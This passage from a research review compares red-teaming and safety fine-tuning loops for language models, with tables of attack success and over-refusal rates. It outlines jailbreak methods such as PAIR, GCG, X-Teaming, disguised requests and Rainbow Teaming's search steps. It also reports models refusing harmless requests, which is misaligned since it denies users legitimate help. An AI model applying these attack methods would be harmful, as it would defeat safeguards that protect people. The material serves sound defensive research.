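| Qwen: harmless requests answered | 96.0% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 98.8% |
| Ministral: X-Teaming ASR | 100% | 95.6% | 78.6% | 27.7% |
| Ministral: harmless requests answered | 96.0% | 90.4% | 83.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek: X-Teaming ASR | 98.7% | 57.2% | 97.5% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek: harmless requests answered | 96.4% | 92.4% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
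| Safin-1: X-Teaming ASR | 64.8% | 58.5% | – | 43.4% |
| Safin-1: harmless requests answered | 88.4% | 84.8% | – | 85.6% |

ReSI did best or tied for best on X-Teaming every time, and it always beat both rivals on harmless requests. On Qwen, MAGIC matched it on X-Teaming with a single fixed method, so there the search mainly saved helpfulness. On DeepSeek, MAGIC did almost nothing to X-Teaming while the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 87.2% to 80.4%. That looks like a method running with the wrong settings. Wen and colleagues had developed MAGIC on the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and a version tuned for DeepSeek might have done better. All of these are single runs. (MAGIC has no result for Safin-1 because its training software can't yet train that model with RL.)

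### Eight accepted rounds, and no scores between them

Zheng and colleagues call ReSI "recursive" in a limited sense, in which the search procedure and the acceptance rule stay fixed and only the target changes. The agent that runs the search doesn't improve from round to round, and in that respect the method is iterative in the same way as MART. ReSI also ran for few rounds, with eight accepted updates across the four models.

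| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Critic SFT, then GRPO, on WildJailbreak and DARWIN attacks | Critic SFT, then GRPO, on JailbreakSkill attacks | – |
| Ministral | Critic SFT on WildJailbreak and DARWIN attacks, then GRPO on WildJailbreak | GRPO on MAGIC attacks | – |
| DeepSeek | A3-style SFT on WildJailbreak | A3-style SFT on JailbreakSkill attacks | A3-style SFT on DARWIN and JailbreakSkill attacks |
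| Safin-1 | A3-style SFT on WildJailbreak | – | – |

The recipes differ between models and rounds, which supports the idea that no single recipe suits every case. Zheng and colleagues publish benchmark results for the original and final models but none for the models in between, so the gain from each round is unknown. Even the detailed Qwen example lacks the scores of the model that entered the round.

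DeepSeek and Safin-1 both used A3-style SFT throughout, so A3 is a fairly close baseline for them. In the table, one ReSI round beat A3 by 15 points on X-Teaming for Safin-1, and three rounds beat it by 19 for DeepSeek. Much of ReSI's advantage may come from better data and a wider search within a round, and less of it from repetition. The two models differ in many ways, so this is only suggestive. A cleaner test would give a single round the same total budget as three.

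Safin-1's only accepted recipe also lists only prompts from WildJailbreak, with no attacks from DARWIN, JailbreakSkill or MAGIC. For that model, ReSI worked more like a careful one-off fine-tuning run than repeated training against an attacker.

#### Why it stopped

Zheng and colleagues write that for all four models the loop ended when no candidate in the next round passed the rule. This seems inconsistent with DeepSeek's three accepted rounds, because the default limit of three rounds would have ended the loop before a fourth could fail. They may have raised the limit for DeepSeek, or the loop may have stopped because it reached the limit.

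A fourth round would probably have failed anyway. DeepSeek's final ASR was 0.70% on WildJailbreak, so the rule would have measured any further gain on H-CoT, where the final ASR was 0%. If the validation ASR was also 0%, no update could have passed, however much safer it made the model, even though X-Teaming still succeeded on 38% of its goals. Qwen was nearly in the same position, with two of 50 attacks still succeeding. The stopping rule depends on what its small validation sets can still measure, so adding a harder attack to them might have kept the loop going.

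### Replay of earlier safety data

A later round of training can undo safety fixes from an earlier one, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) warns that even training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. One remedy is replay, which mixes examples from earlier safety training into the new data.

Dinan and colleagues had gone further and retrained on the attacks from every round. Wang and colleagues had done the same, but still expected that more than two rounds might cause forgetting. Replay needs less data and lets training continue from the latest model, but it only protects against forgetting what the sample covers.

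ReSI describes each data mixture by its fractions of new safety examples, replayed safety examples and ordinary tasks. In DeepSeek's third round, these were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, or 5,040, 1,680 and 1,680 examples. In Ministral's second round, 484 of 1,088 examples were replayed. The other two later rounds, Qwen's second and DeepSeek's second, used no replay.

Nobody has yet shown that replay helped here. Zheng and colleagues didn't compare a round with and without it, and they don't report testing later models on the attacks that beat earlier ones, as Huang and colleagues did for RvB. The low final scores on HarmBench suggest that the models kept their general defences, but particular repairs could still have been lost. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines replay across successive fine-tuning runs, and a similar experiment inside a red-teaming loop would show whether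 replay helps there.

### Safin-1.5

The laboratory's next model, described in *Safin-1.5*, combines ReSI with architectural changes. Safin-1 already had a "safety memory", a learned component that the model can use at any point in a text. The new component, REX, moves knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks into separate modules, which the developer removes before release. ReSI trains the complete model but attacks and tests the version without these modules, since that is the one released.

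This arrangement addresses the tendency of deleted knowledge to return during repeated training. After an ordinary deletion method, Safin-1 scored 56.9% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Further training on general data raised the score to 81.7%, almost the original 82.6%. With REX, the same training raised the score only from 36.2% to 40.8%, and it was 43.7% after ReSI.

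The Safin Team mainly compares its results with Safin-1, but the loop started from Safin-1 with REX and some further general training, so the middle column matters.

| | Safin-1 | Safin-1 with REX (start of loop) | Safin-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-CoT ASR | 82.0% | 64.0% | 14.0% |
| X-Teaming ASR | 64.8% | – | 32.1% |
| WildJailbreak ASR | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench ASR | 0.25% | 1.00% | 1.25% |
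| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 88.4% | 95.2% | 86.8% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 85.6% | 92.6% | 87.1% |

Compared with Safin-1, benign compliance fell by 1.6 points and instruction following improved. Compared with the model that ReSI retrained, compliance fell by 8.4 points and instruction following by 5.5. Under the acceptance rule, that starting model should be the original against which losses are measured, and 8.4 points is nearly three times the tolerance Zheng and colleagues used. Either the validation sample missed most of the loss, or the Safin Team used another reference model or a looser tolerance. How well the rule protects against gradual decline depends on which model it uses as its reference.

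It is also unclear how much of the fall in X-Teaming came from ReSI, because the middle model has no X-Teaming result. The Safin Team refer to a single ReSI round, so we can't tell from this model whether safety memory and replay serve their stated purpose of preserving repairs over many rounds.

### Open models against the leading ones on X-Teaming

Both papers compare their models with four leading ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and two from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

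| Model | X-Teaming ASR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.69% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.73% | 99.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.80% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.85% | 98.8% |
| Qwen after ReSI | 16.98% | 98.8% |
| Ministral after ReSI | 27.67% | 93.2% |
| Safin-1.5 | 32.08% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek after ReSI | 37.74% | 98.4% |
| Safin-1 after ReSI | 43.40% | 85.6% |

All five retrained models resisted X-Teaming better than any of the leading models. But the two Safin models also refused some harmless requests, as the last column shows. Safin-1.5 refused about one in eight at least in part, the largest share of any model in its own paper's comparison. Greater resistance doesn't always have this drawback, since Qwen and DeepSeek both answered over 98% of harmless requests.

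The size of the lead is less certain than it looks in the table. X-Teaming has 159 goals, so every ASR should be a whole number of goals divided by 159. The figures for Luna, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 aren't, so the researchers must have tested or counted those three differently. The judge grades compliance, not usefulness, and a full answer from a more capable model could do more damage. X-Teaming is also only one attack. On H-CoT, Luna's ASR was 8%, lower than the 14% for Safin-1.5 and the 18% for Ministral after ReSI, even though the selection rule had used H-CoT to choose the retrained models.

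## What the target model is trained on, and the cost in refusals

After ReSI, two of the four models refused fewer harmless requests and two refused more. A successful attack shows a developer what went wrong, but the developer has to decide what the target should have done instead before the target can learn from it. The developer also has to choose which harmless requests to train on alongside the attacks, and that choice has a large effect on over-refusal.

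### Where the safe response comes from

MART and SEAS take the safe response from the target itself. This takes little extra work, and the responses are already in the target's style, which seems to help. In the *Index SLM* comparison, training towards human-written refusals made a model refuse too often. But when an attack always works, the target produces no safe response to train on. In that case, Lifelong Safety Alignment uses refusals from another model. CHASE uses the target's own best refusal, and uses another model's only if the target never refuses, which looks like a sensible compromise.

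Critic SFT, one of ReSI's training methods, has no refusals to imitate, because the target learns to critique its own answers. It sees a set of safety rules along with the request and the answer, and the loss is

−log p(critique, verdict | request, answer, rules).

Zheng and colleagues keep an example critique only if its verdict matches a reference label. The target then has to apply what it learned about judging answers when it writes its own answers. Both of Qwen's accepted rounds began with critic SFT followed by GRPO, so it is hard to say how much the critiques contributed.

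Reinforcement learning doesn't need example responses either, but the target model learns nothing from a prompt when all the model's answers earn the same reward. This happened with many of CHASE's attacks.

The table compares the main loops. A dash means no known replay of earlier data.

| Loop | Safe response | Harmless data | Replay | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Annotators, then the model's own best answers | About nine helpfulness examples per safety example | Best answers from earlier versions | Refusals of borderline prompts rose from 15% to 27% with more safety data |
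| MART | Target's own answers | None | – | Helpfulness 3–4% lower after round 4 than round 1 on one test, level on another |
| SEAS | Target's own answers, paired with unsafe ones | 7,000–14,000 ordinary pairs per round | – | Conversation score up, XSTest refusals about level |
| MTSA | Target's own answers, some rewritten under a safety instruction | 1,000 harmless prompts per round | – | AlpacaEval down about one point, conflicting figures on over-refusal |
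| Lifelong Safety Alignment | Another model's refusals | 20,000 ordinary conversations, plus XSTest | All earlier attacks | General ability level, over-refusal unknown |
| CHASE | Target's own refusals, or another model's | A third of the SFT data | – | Answered 44% of harmless XSTest prompts after cycle 1 |
| ReSI on Ministral | Critiques, then rewards | A third of the data at first, later half | Round 2 | Harmless requests answered fell from 96.0% to 93.2% |
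| ReSI on DeepSeek | A suitable answer to each request | 15% harmless requests at first, 52% by round 3, plus 20% general tasks | Round 3 | Harmless requests answered rose from 96.4% to 98.4% |

The loops differ too much to rank the methods by the last column. Their harmless data also differ, since most loops add ordinary questions and conversations, while the A3-style training in ReSI pairs attacks with harmless requests that resemble them.

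### Why attacks alone teach the wrong rule

Suppose every attack in a round hides a harmful request inside a film script, and the developer trains the target to refuse these attacks. To keep the target useful, the developer also trains it on ordinary questions with helpful answers. The target could learn either of two rules from this data.

| Prompt | In the training data? | "Refuse harmful requests" | "Refuse film scripts" |
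|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a film script | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ordinary question | Yes | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless request in a film script | No | Answers | Refuses |
| Plain harmful request | No | Refuses | Answers |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the loss doesn't favor the one the developer wanted. More ordinary questions wouldn't help, because the target would answer them under either rule. Only the last two kinds of prompt can distinguish the rules. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the unwanted kind of rule a refusal shortcut.

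Repeated rounds could make this worse. If the attacker moves from film scripts to medical case notes to legal questions, the target may learn to refuse each in turn.

### WildJailbreak's four types of data

WildJailbreak, the collection from which ReSI draws its starting prompts, covers both of the missing kinds. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how researchers from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and elsewhere built it. They first used GPT-4 to extract about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics, in some 5,700 clusters, from real conversations between users and chatbots. They then had language models disguise plain requests by combining two to seven tactics at a time. The collection has four types of prompt, each with a response:

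- 50,050 plain harmful requests, with refusals
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that contain alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects, with helpful answers
- 82,728 disguised harmful requests, with refusals
- 78,706 disguised harmless requests, which look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful, with helpful answers

The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on about 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, plus 50,000 examples of each type. They then repeated the training with only some of the types. The first three result columns give attack success rates, and the last two give the share of harmless requests the model refused. "Outside jailbreaks" are prompts people wrote to get chatbots to ignore their rules.

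| Safety data | Plain harmful (HarmBench) | Disguised harmful | Outside jailbreaks | Plain harmless (XSTest) | Disguised harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful types | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Both plain types | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
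| Both disguised types | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

When the safety data included disguised harmful requests but no harmless ones, the model refused 54.8% of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Adding disguised harmless requests cut this to 2.8%, while the success rate of disguised attacks rose only from 1.0% to 2.5%. The disguised test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so the fix may work less well on other disguises.

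The harmless data also seem to have made the model safer against unfamiliar attacks. Outside jailbreaks succeeded 44.3% of the time against the model trained only on disguised harmful requests, but 16.0% of the time against the model also trained on harmless counterparts. This fits the film-script example, since a model that refuses familiar disguises has little protection against new ones. The second model may also have trained on more examples, which could explain part of the difference.

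*WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that all four types are necessary. The table supports this only in part, because no version leaves out just one type. The evidence is weakest for plain harmless requests. Adding them to plain harmful ones reduced XSTest refusals from 10.4% to 6.4%, a difference of ten prompts out of 250, but the model trained on all four types refused 8.8%.

The usual tests would have missed the damage. The model trained on both harmful types scored 73.9 on AlpacaEval, compared with 74.6 for the model trained on all four types, and its XSTest refusal rate was only about one point higher. XSTest consists of plain prompts that sound alarming, so it is a poor test of whether a model refuses harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. A low XSTest refusal rate in the other loops is therefore weaker evidence against over-refusal than it appears.

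### Harmless counterparts in A3 and AlphaAlign

For each hypothesis about what triggers a failure, A3 generates 20 harmful queries and 20 harmless counterparts that replace the harmful element. Zhang and colleagues ran ten iterations per problem with five or six hypotheses each, producing 1,000–1,200 queries of each kind before they set some aside for testing.

One of the problems was sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. In the harmless counterpart, the model's first answer is wrong and the user is right to object. Training only on the failures could teach a model never to back down. After training on both kinds of example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on 5.3% of queries from unfamiliar hypotheses and was wrongly defensive on 1.1% of the harmless ones. Its sycophancy on an outside test fell from 68% to 42%, and its MMLU-Pro score barely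 changed.

For jailbreaks that combine several tricks, Zhang and colleagues also tried something closer to an ordinary red-teaming round. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst answers, and trained the model on corrected answers to those. On held-out prompts of the same kinds, the failure rate was 19%, far above their 5% goal, and the model was wrongly defensive on 8.3% of harmless queries. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, these rates were 12.7% and 0.9%. They attribute the poor result to the lack of adaptive search and reweighting of the training data. They show A3's results on these jailbreaks only in charts.

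Training on counterparts doesn't guarantee that a model keeps answering harmless requests. When Zheng and colleagues ran A3 on their four models, benign compliance fell by 3.6 to 5.6 points on each. ReSI's version for DeepSeek did better with a similar training method, but it used different attacks and mixtures. By the third round, harmless requests made up about 65% of its safety examples.

AlphaAlign penalizes over-refusal through its reward. The model first reasons about whether a request is safe, then answers or refuses. A refusal earns a reward if the request is harmful and an equal penalty if it is harmless. Among several answers to a harmless request, those with above-average helpfulness scores earn a bonus. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, only the one scoring 6 gets the bonus. The others lose nothing, so a mediocre answer isn't penalized like a refusal.

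Zhang and colleagues, a different team from A3's, used 3,000 harmful requests and 3,000 ordinary instructions, plus the prompts in XSTest. They compared AlphaAlign with SFT on refusals and helpful answers. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model answered on CoCoNot, a test of over-refusal, and the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal.

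| Model | Harmless answered: start | After SFT | After AlphaAlign | PAIR: start | After SFT | After AlphaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 86.5% | 91.3% | 67.7% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.9% | 84.4% | 91.3% | 10.8% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.1% | 44.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

AlphaAlign answered more harmless requests than SFT on all three models. Its claim to reduce over-refusal holds only for the two smaller ones, since the 7-billion-parameter model lost about three points. Llama's score on school mathematics problems also fell by 8.3 points. SFT's losses show that ordinary harmless data don't prevent over-refusal, even with XSTest's look-alike prompts added. But the SFT models trained on a larger dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

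AlphaAlign detects refusals by matching phrases such as "I am not" and "As an AI", so a harmless answer that began "I am not a doctor, but" could lose reward as a refusal. ReSI adapts AlphaAlign's reward for its safety GRPO but uses a judge to detect refusals, and its harmless prompts resemble the attacks. But for harmful requests, it gives full reward to any answer that scores 3 or less on the five-point harm scale, and an answer can score 3 even if it engages with the request without any warning.

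### How much data a round needs

*WildTeaming at Scale* reports a large gain from mixing only 2,000 safety examples with 150,000 general ones. The gain is in a score that averages the share of harmful requests the model resisted and the share of harmless ones it answered. Raising the score above 95% took up to 60,000 safety examples, and the model's general ability held steady throughout.

In MART, by contrast, a few hundred answers were enough, and adding more did not reliably help. Ge and colleagues changed the quantity by loosening or tightening their thresholds, so larger sets also contained worse answers. Their result therefore doesn't show whether more answers of the same quality would help.

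WildTeaming's model started without safety training and had to learn about every kind of request at once, while a later round of training only has to fix the remaining failures. ReSI's accepted training stages ranged from 18,579 examples in Qwen's first round to 1,088 in Ministral's second. AlphaAlign needed fewer than 200 training steps, though it started mostly from models that already refused plain harmful requests.

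Adding safety data can also make a model refuse more borderline prompts if the harmless data doesn't grow with it. Llama 2's refusals of these prompts rose as its safety data grew and its helpfulness data stayed the same, whereas WildTeaming added harmless look-alikes along with the attacks. A small round is therefore less risky if it is balanced, like Ministral's 1,088 examples, which were half harmful and half harmless.

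For a model that forgets easily, Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing safety data into its general training instead of retraining the finished chat model. This is awkward in a red-teaming loop, where the data comes from attacking a finished model. Lifelong Safety Alignment comes closest to this approach, since it restarts from the original target model each time and trains on all the attacks so far.

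### When the developers measured over-refusal

The loops fall into three groups:

- **Every round:** Diao and colleagues tracked refusals of harmless prompts throughout SEAS. ReSI checks benign compliance for every full-scale candidate, but Zheng and colleagues publish full test results only for the starting and final models. RvB tests its guardrail on harmless prompts in each round.
- **Once:** Microsoft published XSTest results for the finished Phi-3 models. The CHASE researchers measured over-refusal only after the first of three cycles, when it was already severe. Meta measured Llama 2's refusals in a separate experiment on the amount of safety data.
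- **No usable figures:** Ge and colleagues scored MART's helpfulness in every round but never tested over-refusal. Wang and colleagues trained on XSTest, so they could no longer use it as a test. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 did not get worse on its over-refusal tests, without giving numbers. MTSA's text and results table disagree about whether over-refusal rose.

Of the loops that retrain a target model, SEAS is the only one known to have tested the target in every round on harmless requests written in the style of its own attacks. These 300 prompts are the closest match to the disguised harmless requests that the WildTeaming models refused. The SEAS target refused fewer of the 300 as the rounds went on.

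## How many rounds are run, what each adds and why they stop

Developers usually choose the number of rounds before they know what each will add. Most academic loops run two to four rounds, and a few run ten or more. Companies add roughly one round per model release.

The table compares the main loops. A gain is the fall in a score during one round, divided by the score at the start of that round, so a fall from 40% to 30% is a gain of 25%. Each loop has its own score, so gains can be compared within a row but not between rows. A dash means the figure or reason is not known.

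| Loop | Rounds | How the attacker changes | Score | First gain | Last gain | Stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | 3 | People adapt | Workers' average score | 44% | 38% | – |
| Wallace and colleagues, reading task | 20 | People adapt | Accuracy on specialists' test | – | – | Accuracy was levelling off |
| Llama 2 | Several | People adapt | Red team's finds per hour | 75% over all rounds | – | – |
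| MART | 4 | SFT on successes | Anthropic's prompts | 44% | 5% | Too few new examples |
| SEAS on Llama 3 | 3 | DPO | Anthropic's prompts | 81% | 22% | Left for future work |
| MTSA on Zephyr | 3 | DPO | RedQueen attack | 46% | 20% | Number set in advance |
| Lifelong Safety Alignment | 2 | SFT on successes | Five outside attacks | 6% | 59% | – |
| *CHASE* | 3 | RL | Five outside attacks | 43% | 29% | – |
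| FORK | 4 | Written skills | Average over its own attackers | 28% | None | – |
| Tava | 12 | RL | – | – | – | Number set in advance, then doubled |
| ReSI | 1–3 | Existing attack methods | – | – | – | No candidate passed its rule |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1 | Attacks optimised again | TAP attacks by email | 46% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6, then GPT-6 Astra | 1 per release | RL | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 4% | 69% | Still running |

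In six of the seven academic loops with figures for both the first and last rounds, the last round gained less than the first. This is partly because the first round of MART and of SEAS was also the target's first safety training. Lifelong Safety Alignment is the exception because its hardened starting model already resisted four of the five outside attacks and did not resist the fifth until the second round. OpenAI's two figures also rise, but they compare different models, and GPT-6 Astra had extra safeguards switched on.

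Of these loops, only MART, ReSI and the reading task stopped because of something their developers had measured. Developers therefore mostly chose the usual three or four rounds in advance, so that number is weak evidence of how many rounds would have been useful.

### Why the gains shrink

Gains can shrink from round to round for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. More searching helps if successful attacks have become scarce, but it does little if the attacker keeps finding the same attacks or if the test can no longer detect improvement.

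When fewer attacks succeed, there are fewer usable training examples, even though the attacker still writes varied prompts. This shortage ended MART, and the SEAS run on Qwen2.5 was approaching the same problem. At that run's final success rate of 1.1%, collecting 2,000 successes would take about 182,000 attempts. A developer can check whether the shortage is limiting progress by making the extra attempts once, training on the new successes and testing whether the target becomes safer against outside attacks.

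A narrowed attacker still has plenty of successes, but they resemble one another. Tava originally planned to analyse six rounds and extended the runs to twelve after seeing the results. The attacker that trained alongside its target had lost 11% of its variety by round six and 45% by round twelve, so stopping as planned would have missed most of the loss.

Two other checks would also have missed it. A measure of shared three-word sequences barely changed in any of Tava's runs, so a check on wording, like DART's BLEU score, could have passed an attacker that had converged on one approach. The target's training figures also looked good. In each of the last five rounds, it favoured the desired answer more strongly than the original model did on all of the final 20 training pairs, yet most of the attacker's new attacks still worked. The target had learned the few dozen pairs in each update without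 learning to resist the next batch of attacks.

Not every study finds narrowing. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that its trained attackers wrote more varied attacks than the untrained one. It also reports, as evidence of novelty, that the trained attackers' prompts were much less probable under the untrained model, but this is weak evidence because odd or garbled text is improbable too. Timing could explain the disagreement about variety. Tava's co-trained attacker wrote more varied attacks than the untrained one from its third to its ninth update, and only later fell well below it. But the training methods differ, and self-play may preserve variety better. A developer can only tell whether attacks are narrowing by measuring variety in every round.

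#### Tests that have nothing left to measure

A model can resist every attack in a fixed test long before it is safe. After one cycle, the *CHASE* target resisted every direct request in the standard JailbreakBench test and every attack prepared in advance with PAIR and GCG. But when PAIR could adapt to the target's refusals, the target's StrongREJECT score on requests from the same benchmark had fallen only from 0.705 to 0.565. Two more cycles roughly halved it, to 0.278. A developer who relied on the prepared attacks would have stopped after the first cycle and missed this further reduction.

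*EvoDefense* (2026) is one of the few papers to vary the number of rounds. It tests a black-box defence, which needs no access to the model's parameters, on HarmBench with 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds. The biggest improvement usually came in the second round. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, the success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 8.1% to 2.8% and that of GCG attacks from 2.5% to 0.9%. After two to five rounds, the results levelled off or got slightly worse.

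This looks like a plateau, but the test may be too small to show one. The published percentages are all consistent with a test of 320 requests. If that was its size, PAIR's successes fell from 26 to 9 and GCG's from 8 to 3. The clearest setback was another attack's success rate rising from 4.4% to 6.6% by the fifth round, but that would mean a change from 14 successes to 21, which could be chance. Any benefit from running ten rounds may have been too small to detect with only three GCG successes left, or there may have been none. The paper's main results come from a single round, for efficiency.

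#### Budgets and over-refusal

Sometimes the loop stops while results are still changing. Guo and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate in MTSA rose with each of three rounds, and the final attacker compared well with other methods on both harmfulness and variety. MTSA stopped because the number of rounds was fixed, and simulating conversations is slow, not because attacks ran out or became less varied. *Learning to Attack and Defend* likewise gives every version 300 steps of joint training. In RvB, the fourth round cost more than four times as much as the first, so a loop may not be worth continuing even when it could go on.

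Over-refusal should stop a loop when every update that makes the target safer also makes it refuse too many harmless requests. No published loop clearly stopped for this reason. ReSI's rule could have stopped a loop this way, but for DeepSeek the safety condition more likely blocked the updates. CHASE ran two more cycles after its target's compliance with harmless requests fell by more than ReSI's rule allows.

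Over-refusal doesn't explain the plateau in FORK. Man and colleagues found that, with no attacker present, the agent completed between 81.5% and 85.6% of its harmless tasks under every version of the guardrail. The other explanations also fit poorly. About a third of attacks still worked, so there was plenty left to learn from and measure, and different attackers were strongest against different guardrails. The remaining explanation is the fixed model that applied the guardrail's rules.

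### Attacking the retrained model again

The fairest test of a round is to run the whole search again on the retrained model. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rainbow Teaming*, with the search method that Meta also used on Llama 3.

Rainbow Teaming fills a grid with attack prompts. One side of the grid lists ten kinds of risk, such as fraud, and the other lists ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for its combination. The search repeats these steps 2,000 times:

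1. Pick a prompt at random from the grid, and pick a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts work badly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and then its style. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Send the new prompt to the target.
4. Have a judge model compare the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew. The prompt with the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

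The grid stops one successful trick from crowding out every other risk and style. But the categories overlap, so the similarity filter matters too. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike, with their overlap score rising from 0.42 to 0.79.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-Chat 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. They trained the model on the prompts from 12 of the runs, paired with refusals that the 70-billion-parameter version had written under a safety instruction. They then tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three runs. The share that worked fell from 92% before training to 0.3%, or one prompt, afterwards. PAIR's success rate on a separate set of requests fell from 14% to zero.

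Then they ran the search again on the retrained model, and 39% of the new grid's prompts worked, a reduction of 58%. The reduction on the held-out prompts had been over 99%, but those prompts closely resembled the training data because they came from separate runs of the same kind of search against the same old model. A 58% reduction is still a large gain for one round. The evidence is also unusually clean, because none of the models doing the searching had trained in between, so the drop reflects a change in the target.

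It is less clear how much the training harmed the model in other ways. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, and the average helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513. Samvelyan and colleagues attributed the drop in helpfulness to training on attacks alone and expected that adding ordinary helpfulness data would prevent it. None of these scores measures refusals of harmless requests that look like attacks.

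Three other loops allow a similar comparison.

| Attack success rate | Old attacks, old target | Old attacks, retrained target | New attacks, retrained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 92% | 0.3% | 39% |
| Lifelong Safety Alignment, round 1 | 73% | 4% | 9% |
| SEAS on Llama 3, round 1 | 54.9% | 16.4% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 92% | 18% | Up to 94.6% |

Retraining always cut the success of old attacks sharply, but the share of that gain that held against new attacks ranged from nearly all to none. The SEAS row understates the target's progress because the attacker had also been trained. The new attacker succeeded 88.2% of the time against the original target and 59.0% against the retrained one. Gemini's last figure is for the strongest attack only, and weaker attacks succeeded much less often.

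Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of searching and retraining to lower the 39%, but they didn't run any. Their result is evidence that one round leaves problems to fix, but it doesn't show how much a second would help.

### One large round or several smaller ones

Repeating the loop of red-teaming and fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it works better than collecting many attacks on the original model and training once with the same effort. The same effort could mean the same number of training examples or the same number of attempted attacks.

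In an invented example, an attacker divides its attempts equally between fictional stories, which work 60% of the time, and medical pretexts, which work 4% of the time. The developer wants 640 successful attacks to train on and collects them either in one round or in two rounds of 320. Training on the first 320 cuts the success rate of stories to 4%.

| | Attempts | Successful stories | Successful medical pretexts |
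|---|---|---|---|
| One large round | 2,000 | 600 | 40 |
| Two rounds: first | 1,000 | 300 | 20 |
| Two rounds: second | 8,000 | 160 | 160 |
| Two rounds: total | 9,000 | 460 | 180 |

The two schemes produce the same number of training examples, but the repeated one produces more than four times as many examples of the rarer weakness and needs four and a half times as many attempts. If the developer made all 9,000 attempts on the original model, they would find 2,700 stories and 180 medical pretexts. Keeping all the pretexts and 460 of the stories would give the same training set in one round.

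That works only if the developer can sort attacks by type, as Rainbow Teaming's grid does. Repeated rounds shift attention to rarer weaknesses without anyone having to name them. They can also find weaknesses introduced by retraining, which no search of the original model could reveal.

#### The available comparisons

No published safety experiment seems to compare one large round with several smaller ones while matching both data and search effort. The closest is the twenty-round reading task, where workers who attacked a frozen model, in effect one very large round, produced worse training data than those who attacked a regularly retrained model.

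The single-pass control in SEAS doesn't show how good one large batch of data from attacks on the original target would have been, because most of the control's data came from attacks on later targets.

Several experiments instead freeze the attacker and keep updating the defence. Man and colleagues trained one version of FORK's guardrail against only the original attacker. On their separate benchmark, it let through 35.8% of attacks, compared with 31.1% for the guardrail trained against an evolving attacker, and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks under attack (64.2% against 68.4%). The gap in attacks is about 22 of the 474 test scenarios, from one training run of each version. *AEGIS* (2025), which improves the written prompts of an attacker and a prompt-injection detector, also reports that a detector trained on a static set of attacks caught fewer new ones than one trained against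 an evolving attacker, though it shows the size of the difference only in charts. In their GPT-Red experiments, Wallace and colleagues also found that the target became more robust when the attacker kept being updated than when it was frozen.

In all these results, a changing attacker helps. But a frozen attacker is a greater handicap than running only one large round, because a large round can use a strong attacker or several attackers.

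The source of the attacks can matter more than the number of rounds. The CHASE researchers repeated their first cycle with the same training pipeline but used attacks collected from PAIR instead of their own attacker's prompts. The resulting target averaged a StrongREJECT score of about 0.14 against PAIR, better than the 0.25 that three full cycles of CHASE achieved, but PAIR no longer counted as an outside attack because the target had been trained on it. The target did much worse against most of the other attacks, and its average over all five was 0.342, compared with 0.272 for one ordinary cycle.

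A direct test would start both schemes from the same model and give them the same number of attempts, the same number of training examples and the same mix of harmless data. It would then train a new attacker against each finished target, with equal budgets, and compare how often the targets refuse harmless requests that resemble the attacks. It would also need several runs of each scheme, since attackers trained from the same starting point can drift apart within two updates, as Tava's did.

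#### R2D2: new attacks at every training step

If shorter rounds are better, the extreme case is to update the attacks at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which they contrast with MART's four batches of new attacks. Their attacker is GCG, which builds strings meant to make the target begin its answer with a chosen harmful text.

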